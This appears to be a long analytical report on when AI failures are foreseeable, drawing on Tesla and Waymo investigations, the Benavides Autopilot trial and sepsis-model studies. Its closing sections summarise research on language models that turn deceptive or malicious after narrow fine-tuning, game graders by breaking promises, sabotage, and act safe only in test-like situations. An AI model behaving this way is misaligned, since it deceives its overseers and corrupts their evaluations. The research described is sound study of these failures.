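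Reports filed under the crash order prompted the inquiry, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. The order's deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so an investigator would need to establish when Tesla learned of this one to judge whether the report was late. Tesla started work on the update the day after it reported the crash, which suggests that preparing the report prompted the work.

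NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it presumably would have made no difference in the other six. The agency is concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", and is studying six more recent incidents. In March 2026, 20 months after Tesla started work on the update, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

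Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. This is a failure to collect data, and a company that fails in this way should not be able to cite a low number of crashes in its defense.

Distribution shift may not be the explanation, because the detector missed common road conditions or warned drivers only just before impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how many of the detector's training, validation and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, which would help settle the point. It also asks why Tesla changed an alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers ignore alarms that sound too often, but it would need tests showing that drivers still noticed the new version. The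 request also covers Tesla's public claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which would undermine almost any warning about fog.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). By December 5, 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation, so its concerns have not become findings.

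### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on. The software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. After that release, it could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car move.

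Waymo handled several steps well. It detected the first known case through its monitoring on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. All 3,067 cars had the fix by November 17, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior and no collisions.

After the Atlanta incident, the Austin school district searched its own bus camera footage for similar violations and found some that its drivers had never reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In its November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured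 the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, although some cars did not receive the fix until nearly two weeks after that letter.

Waymo did worst at restricting use. The district demanded that it stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. In an email from NHTSA's defects office, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would comply. Waymo refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Stopping for eight hours a day would have cost Waymo many fares, but it could have offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with school bus stops at those times.

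Violations continued after the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, five more than in the November letter. The district had earlier calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week. If schools were open for five of the eight weeks between the letter and the January count, that rate would lead to seven or eight violations on average, but five or fewer would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Austin's figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the fix helped.

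Some of the later violations may also have had another cause. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The August release may not explain all the earlier violations either. FOX 7 Austin counts Austin's violations from the first week of classes in August, but Waymo did not deploy that release widely until mid-September. If any of the cars involved did not yet have the release, the software also had an older problem.

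In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have helped. If the count covered two months of school before the fix and nine after it, a fix that halved the weekly rate would still leave 69 percent of incidents in the later period. NHTSA has withheld the total, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure of violations, since Waymo's first known violation did not lead to one.

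### Failures that nobody reports

A crash leaves wreckage, and a camera on a school bus may record a driving error. But when software fails to warn of sepsis, the patient gets sicker until a doctor notices, and the ward staff may not realize that the software should have raised an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what later happened to patients, to find sepsis cases the model had missed. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the hospital used, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged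 had sepsis.

Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by then. It may have performed this badly at Michigan from the start, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, so the study does not prove that the model had deteriorated. Either way, a developer waiting for complaints would not have learned of the problem. If staff report one miss in 20, there is still about a 5 percent chance that nobody has reported any after 58 misses. For this kind of product, collecting reports has to include checking predictions against later diagnoses, which requires the hospital's cooperation.

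People report false alarms because false alarms interrupt them. The Michigan nurses, for example, complained of too many sepsis alerts. A developer that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to make its system issue fewer alerts, and may increase the number of misses without hearing about them.

Tesla faced complaints about cars that braked for no apparent reason. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its inquiry into the braking on July 2, 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard. In a letter to Tesla the same day, NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had caused more missed detections. If Tesla measured only false alarms, its retest was incomplete because it didn't check whether the system missed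 more.

### When an update causes the next failure

The August release made a previously harmless Waymo feature faulty without changing the feature itself. Testing only the part engineers changed might not have revealed this. A careful developer also reruns old scenarios, including ones that seem unrelated to the update, and compares the new version's behavior with the old one's.

Releasing an update to a few cars first can catch what those tests miss. Suppose a new fault appears once in 200,000 miles and the fleet drives two million miles a week. With the update on every car, the fault would appear about ten times a week. With the update on a tenth of the cars, it would appear about once a week, and the developer would have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once within three weeks. But a gradual release delays the benefit. If the update fixes something dangerous, the developer should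 restrict the remaining cars until they receive it.

Remote updating makes the remedy much cheaper. If a garage repair costs $150 per car, repairing 3.2 million cars costs $480 million, and some owners never bring their cars in. Sending software to the same cars costs little once engineers have written and tested it. This lowers the burden $B$ in Learned Hand's formula, so leaving a known fault in place becomes harder to justify. The manufacturer's-control rule in the European directive supports the same conclusion.

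Software alone can't fix some faults. NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying only on cameras. If software can't recover what glare hides from a camera, an effective repair might require new sensors, at a cost closer to that of a repair in a garage. Tesla could still restrict FSD in glare by remote update.

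### Do strict duties discourage companies from looking?

A company may prefer not to learn of a fault if knowing about it triggers an expensive duty. Suppose a $1 million search would find a fault that costs $20 million to fix and will cause $50 million of injuries if left alone. If companies are liable only for faults they know about, searching and repairing costs $21 million, while not looking costs nothing. If they are also liable for faults they should have found, not looking costs $50 million, so searching is cheaper.

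The argument that liability discourages companies from looking for problems is a good one against duties that depend only on actual knowledge, but much weaker against duties to monitor. The phrase "should have known" in section 10 reduces this incentive, though the comment excusing most sellers from constant monitoring restores some of it. Germany's duty to look for problems leaves companies less room to avoid liability by not looking. Courts still have to be able to tell when a company failed to look, which is difficult if it never kept the logs.

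A company that reports a failure also gives regulators and future claimants evidence against itself. American aviation reduces this problem for near misses. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar program could work for cars that pass school buses without hitting anyone, because the main purpose then is to prevent the first injury. It would be harder to defend after a crash, when the injured person may need the same report to prove that the company already knew about the problem.

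## How courts have treated Autopilot and robotaxi crashes

Few lawsuits over automated driving reach a jury, because companies usually settle first. The most important exception is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible in August 2025 for a death in a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that Tesla could have foreseen a perception error.

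### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road. Because the road was not a highway, the car limited its cruise control to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

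The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The issue was therefore whether Tesla could foresee that drivers would rely too much on Autopilot and use it on roads it was not designed for, not whether the system could recognize what was in front of it.

The software detected the Tahoe but may not have identified it as a hazard. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the car had probably failed to brake or warn because of the Tahoe's orientation, visual noise, the lighting, missing lane information and the car's speed. Tesla said it had designed the braking and warning functions for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. An unusual scene may therefore have contributed to the crash, but the plaintiffs' main theories did not depend on that.

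### Why two claims reached the jury

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the claimant. She dismissed two of the four claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them, but Bloom called this "specious". The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said.

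The other two claims, for defective design and inadequate warnings, were based on strict liability, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness. Under one Florida test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Plaintiffs don't have to show that a better design was available. Foreseeability under this test concerns how people will use the car, which is usually much easier to predict than how its software will fail.

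One design-defect theory was that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads outside its operational design domain (ODD). The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature, Autosteer, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla argued that the driver decides where to use a level 2 system, but the car had identified the type of road and lowered its maximum cruising speed accordingly. Tesla also already prevented drivers from using Autosteer with a door open or a seat belt unfastened, so it did not leave every safety decision to them.

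Another theory was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked for hands on the wheel by sensing turning force. If the driver ignored repeated warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, but McGee could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, and took two and a half minutes on average to turn Autopilot back on.

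Moore said that suspending Autopilot for a week after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. But even if no earlier suspension had still been running, the strikeout earlier in the same drive would have turned Autopilot off. This reasoning fails mainly if the threat of suspension had made McGee more attentive, which would also have made the crash less likely. Tesla later adopted a one-week suspension.

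Tesla argued more broadly that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that he wasn't looking, that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. Bloom answered that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and the experts inferred that he would have paid more attention without it.

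That inference is plausible but not certain, and a jury could have rejected it. The more basic weakness in Tesla's argument is that driver-assistance systems need to monitor drivers because drivers can be inattentive. A maker whose system monitors them poorly therefore cannot easily treat a driver's inattention as an unrelated cause.

The claim about warnings also depended on how one described the danger. Tesla said that everyone knows not to drive while distracted. Bloom said the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. In 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that the car would brake for a large solid object, such as an alien spaceship, even if its vision system did not recognize it. A company that has said this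 publicly will find it hard to argue later that it had not considered odd-looking obstacles.

McGee had not read the manual, which normally defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla made the manual hard to find on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left that dispute to the jury. She found the on-screen messages closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death.

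### Which other accidents the jury could hear about

Claimants often want to use earlier accidents as evidence. Under the rule that applied in *Benavides*, an earlier accident must be substantially similar to the one in dispute and not too remote in time, and its value as evidence must outweigh the risk of prejudice or confusion. Without this rule, jurors might hold a company liable because of its reputation rather than the facts of the case. To apply the rule, a judge has to decide how generally to describe an accident, which is the same issue as in the dispute about the overturned truck.

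The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) admitted evidence of three Tesla crashes. Two were collisions with trailers, at Williston and Delray Beach. The third happened in Kanagawa, Japan, where a Tesla sped up after the vehicle ahead moved aside to avoid an obstruction. Tesla pointed out that none of these drivers was pressing the accelerator, reaching for a dropped object or holding the wheel. Judge Bloom replied that all of them were distracted despite Tesla's monitoring, so the crashes could show that Tesla knew its monitoring had this problem. Whether a driver was pressing the accelerator might matter to a claim about braking, but not to one about monitoring.

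To argue that the Kanagawa crash was similar to McGee's, the plaintiffs said that Tesla's sensors had failed to detect a stationary vehicle in both crashes. But elsewhere they relied on evidence that McGee's car had detected the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs also wanted to use 229 other accidents as evidence, 211 of them from an NHTSA report. Bloom first excluded them all because the plaintiffs had not supplied basic facts such as car models and collision types. A week later, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) partly reversed this, because courts require less similarity when an accident is offered only to show that the company had notice of a defect. Even crashes after McGee bought his car could show notice, because Tesla could have updated its software remotely. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense side, describes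 the court as admitting only a narrow set of comparable crashes, but that description was no longer accurate after the reversal.

Tesla wanted to show that no other car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, so its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. The same rule applied to these tests, but the two sides switched positions. Tesla now argued that a general resemblance was enough, while the plaintiffs objected that the test road had no T-junction and that its signs were too small.

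| Evidence | What it was meant to show | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Kanagawa and Delray Beach crashes | The defects and Tesla's notice of them | Admitted |
| Crashes in NHTSA's report from before McGee's | Notice only | Admitted on reconsideration |
| Daytime tests at 25 mph, approaching a target from behind | What other 2019 cars could do | Excluded |
| Night tests at about 60 mph, approaching the side of a vehicle | What other 2019 cars could do | Admitted |

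These rulings suggest that lawyers should decide what an earlier failure is meant to prove before they describe it. If a pedestrian detector had already missed people in fog, those misses could show that its developer knew of the problem, even if the streets and the pedestrians' clothing differed from those in the crash at issue. The earlier misses would need to resemble the one in the crash much more closely to show that fog caused it.

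Bloom applied the federal bar on NTSB reports to the board's safety recommendations and to reports on other crashes. When she allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, she had relied partly on the NTSB's 2017 recommendation that Tesla restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. The jury deciding those damages could not hear about the recommendation, so the plaintiffs had to prove Tesla's knowledge with other evidence, such as NHTSA's records and the factual reports of individual NTSB investigators.

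### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

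The verdict does not show whether the jury accepted the design argument about monitoring, the one about the ODD, or both. It does not bind other courts, and another jury could divide the fault differently on the same evidence. It is also not evidence of how often cars using Autopilot crash compared with other cars.

After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the court should not have admitted evidence of dissimilar accidents. The Chamber adds that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot, that General Motors already restricted its own system, and that a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness by drivers. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger, since a precaution can be reasonable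 before most companies adopt it. It is less clear whether Autopilot's design caused this crash.

The punitive damages are more vulnerable. *Banner v. Tesla* arose from the Delray Beach crash, which killed Jeremy Banner. In 2023, a Florida trial judge found that Tesla had created a foreseeable zone of risk, Florida's usual test for a duty of care, and allowed a claim for punitive damages. A state appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the appeals court found no evidence that Tesla knew or should have known that its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. The appeals court called the features "state-of-the-art" and refused to punish Tesla for failing to provide technology "that did not exist".

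The two rulings required different kinds of foresight. Creating a foreseeable zone of risk requires foreseeing only the class of failure, but knowing that a feature is "likely" to kill requires some idea of how often it will do so. "Likely" is still ambiguous, because deaths can be nearly certain across a fleet and extremely unlikely on any one trip.

Bloom declined to follow the appeals court because the record before her contained more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it. But the Williston crash, the NTSB's recommendation and General Motors' restricted system also came before Banner's crash. The courts may have differed more because of the evidence presented and the precaution at issue. Reliable braking for crossing trailers may not have existed in 2019, but software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads did. Federal courts usually follow a state's appeals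 courts on state-law questions its supreme court has not decided, so *Banner* is probably Tesla's best argument on punitive damages.

Tesla also disputes the amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap is nearly $130 million if only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages counts, which would make the award too high, and about $387 million if the whole amount counts. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia favor the lower cap if the court does not throw out the judgment entirely, and that they argue excessive punitive damages deter innovation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes any punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. A driver can be mostly to blame for a crash while a company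 is reckless about the same danger, so this objection is not decisive, but it makes such a large award harder to defend.

### Other Tesla verdicts and settlements

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose car had swerved into a curb on a city street. Tesla relied partly on its manual, which told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs used a similar limit as evidence against Tesla. One likely reason for the difference is that *Benavides* involved a bystander, who, unlike a driver, had not taken a risk by ignoring the limit.

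The other trial, in Riverside, California, concerned a fatal crash. After four days of deliberation, the jury found by nine to three that the car did not have a manufacturing defect, which is a different question from whether Autopilot's design was safe. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the driver had been drinking. It also says the jury "had no trouble" clearing Tesla, which the long deliberation and split vote contradict.

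Tesla has settled many of the other cases. It settled a suit over the 2018 Mountain View crash just before trial. After the *Benavides* verdict, it settled several pending cases and retired the Autopilot name, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Its 2026 settlements include one over a car that hit a parked fire truck and one over a pedestrian killed in low visibility, the condition at the center of NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras. A trial in either case could have tested more directly than *Benavides* whether Tesla should have foreseen that its system would fail to perceive a hazard.

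These settlements do not show that Tesla was at fault. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing $240 million at trial. Its expected loss is $48 million, so it would save money on average by settling for anything less, even if it believed it had done nothing wrong. A settlement also usually leaves no public finding about what the software perceived or what the company knew. And because companies choose which cases to settle, the few that reach a verdict are not a representative sample.

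### After the Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, and the company settled with her relatives within two weeks. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors instead charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

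The only person convicted was the operator, the person whose inattention Uber could most easily have foreseen. Uber had assigned a single operator to watch a system that rarely needed help, and had added the one-second delay to its software. Because of the settlement and the guilty plea, no trial examined whether those decisions were reasonable.

Three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Later that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report omitting the dragging, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Both federal penalties were for how Cruise reported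 the crash, and no court decided whether the company should have foreseen that its software would misread a collision and keep driving.

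## Applying the test to language models and agents

A large language model can draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question, and an agent built on one can also send email, spend money and operate machines. When such a system causes harm, its developer may say that the request was unlike anything in the training data. Investigators can test this claim for a pedestrian detector by comparing the accident image with the training images, but it is unclear what they should compare for a general-purpose language model.

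### Why the training distribution is hard to state

To show a distribution shift, investigators need to know how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs in training and in use. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data. Even if they did, there would be no single training distribution, because they train a model in stages that differ in both the inputs and the standard of correctness.

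| Stage | Input | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The beginning of a text, mostly from the web | The next word |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A request or problem | A worked answer |
| Training on human preferences | A request and several possible answers | The answer people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | A task in an artificial environment | Whatever the automatic grader scores highly |
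| Use | A customer's request, often with real tools | What the customer and other people need |

In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on how developers train current models, Lambert (2026) says that reinforcement learning uses about a million environments. This stage now generally uses more computing power than pre-training, so a description of the web text alone would leave out much of what shaped the model.

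Liu and colleagues note that when there are several training distributions, a shift means the distribution in use differs from all of them. By that definition, almost every language model is always under distribution shift, even when it answers well. The developer's claim that the model was under distribution shift would therefore be true, but it would not explain the failure.

The mathematics has the same problem. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure a shift by its total variation distance $\Delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of cases. It runs from 0 to 1. If the training set is very large, their theorem implies that

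$$\text{error rate in use} \le \text{error rate in training} + 2\Delta$$

A model with a training error of 1 percent and a $\Delta$ of 0.02 will therefore be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. But a domain classifier could probably tell customers' prompts from web pages with 95 percent accuracy, since few web pages are requests to an assistant. That would make $\Delta$ at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, and the theorem would allow any error rate.

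A prompt's exact wording is a poor guide to whether it was unfamiliar, because a new prompt can still be typical, just as the new photographs in an ordinary test set can be. Long prompts are almost always new. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for training language models. If each token in a 50-token prompt had just ten plausible values, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible prompts, and the collection could contain only about 3 × 10¹² of them.

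### Text overlap and probability

An investigator could call a prompt familiar if similar text appears in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces a model's output back to its training text by searching for the longest word-for-word matches. An investigator could run the same kind of search on a prompt. This requires access to the training data, so outsiders can do it for open research models but not for most commercial ones.

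Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source. A programmer would recognize the renamed code as the same program. Matching can also overstate similarity, since "turn the stove on" and "turn the stove off" share most of their words but require opposite actions.

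A language model assigns a probability to any text, so an investigator with access to the model could instead treat low-probability text as unfamiliar. This method needs no training data, but it can fail badly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model toward text with extreme readability scores. Some of the results were far outside the range of the training data and unlike anything a person would write, but the model still assigned them a high probability.

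### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Sorting prompts by task works better, because researchers can estimate how common a task is without seeing the training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple rule can solve for any input. In one, the models had to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, then made less probable versions by replacing some words and very improbable versions by shuffling the words. The same rule decodes all three kinds. GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was a very improbable one.

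The frequency of the task mattered too. The 13-place cipher, which people use online to hide the answers to puzzles, is about 60 times as common as a 2-place cipher, and both models did much better on it. GPT-4 correctly put 42 percent of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23 percent into a rare form.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of improbable answers with Bayes' rule:

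$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

If a model applied the cipher's rule perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would not matter. When it applies the rule imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the model tends to give the most ordinary one. With a 12-place cipher, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The error reads like a normal sentence, so a user might not notice it.

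Training a model to reason reduces the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first (99.9 percent against 100), whereas earlier models had done much worse on some rare tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

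Current models are much stronger, so we can't infer their error rates from these figures. A developer can still use the pattern to choose tests. Suppose a hospital uses a model to copy prescriptions into its records. Even without knowing the training distribution, the developer can suspect that the model might change an unusual dose into a common one. The developer can then test the model on 3,000 prescriptions with unusual doses and measure how often that happens.

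### New combinations of familiar steps

A prompt might be unfamiliar because it combines skills the model has learned only separately. Zhao and colleagues tested this with small models they trained from scratch, so they knew what the training data contained. One operation shifted each letter of a string 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moved the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the steps.

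When the test used pairs of operations from the training data, the models got every problem completely right. When the training data contained three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, they got 0.01 percent right, although they had seen both operations in training. In some of these tests, the written reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong. Adding about 15 examples of the missing kind per 100,000 was enough for a model to learn it quickly, so the fault was easy to fix once somebody had noticed it.

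Two larger models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after further training on these puzzles. But the puzzles are much narrower than ordinary language, and a model that has learned many thousands of combinations may handle new ones better than a model that has learned three.

Novelty doesn't always lead to failure. In 2026, AI models solved long-open mathematical problems, whose solutions cannot have been in the training data because nobody had found them. On a smaller scale, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) used ChatGPT repeatedly to construct proofs of new results, which the researchers then checked. These successes don't show how often the models succeed, because mathematicians can discard failed attempts and check a finished proof before relying on it. A person who acts on a model's medical advice often can't do either.

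A developer that blames a failure on a new combination of skills should therefore show that the model does well on each skill separately and badly when a task requires them together. For example, a model might convert pounds to kilograms correctly and calculate a dose per kilogram correctly, but make mistakes when a question requires both. Developers can look for such failures before release, because a product that relies on 40 skills has only 780 pairs to test.

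### When narrow training changes behavior elsewhere

Companies often fine-tune a general model by training it further on examples of one job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code and were surprised by the result. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also began to give malicious advice, act deceptively and assert that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

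In such a case, the user's question may be ordinary, and the model might have given a good answer before the fine-tuning. Investigators should put the question to the model as it was before and after the fine-tuning, because comparing the question with the training data would not reveal the cause.

Whether a developer could have foreseen this failure depends on when it fine-tuned the model. In 2024, a company had little reason to suspect that training a model on bad code would make it hostile in conversation. Betley and colleagues have since published their result, so this class of failure is now known, and a developer would find it much harder to use the development-risks defense for a model it fine-tuned in 2026.

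The rate of emergent misalignment is harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers. Related experiments give conflicting evidence about when the effect occurs. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks also committed sabotage, whereas *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that cheated without becoming as broadly harmful.

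MacDiarmid and colleagues also found three remedies. Developers can prevent the cheating, add varied safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that exercise, so that it doesn't learn to cheat in general. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training on beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behavior in other areas. A developer that fine-tunes a model for one job therefore has reason to test it on others, whether it expects behavior there to improve or get worse.

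### What reinforcement learning favors

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do whatever the grader scores highly, even when its developer wants something else. Researchers call this form of goal misgeneralization reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's preferences from the developer's by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise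 87 percent of the time after the first set of documents and 9 percent after the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

The researchers used versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures do not describe a model that customers could use. The documents may also have had a side effect, since both sets made the earlier version break the promise much less often than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The growing gap between the two sets' results is still good evidence that the later version's behavior depended more on what the grader supposedly wanted.

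Varying the training tasks, the usual remedy for a shortcut, may not work here. Placing the coin randomly in CoinRun helped because an agent that always ran right would then miss some coins. But a model that tracks the grader can score well however much the tasks vary. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such ideas on real models.

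Good test scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that, in four controlled environments, language models could learn to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, or to alter a score field they could access. Their ordinary scores sometimes stayed the same or improved.

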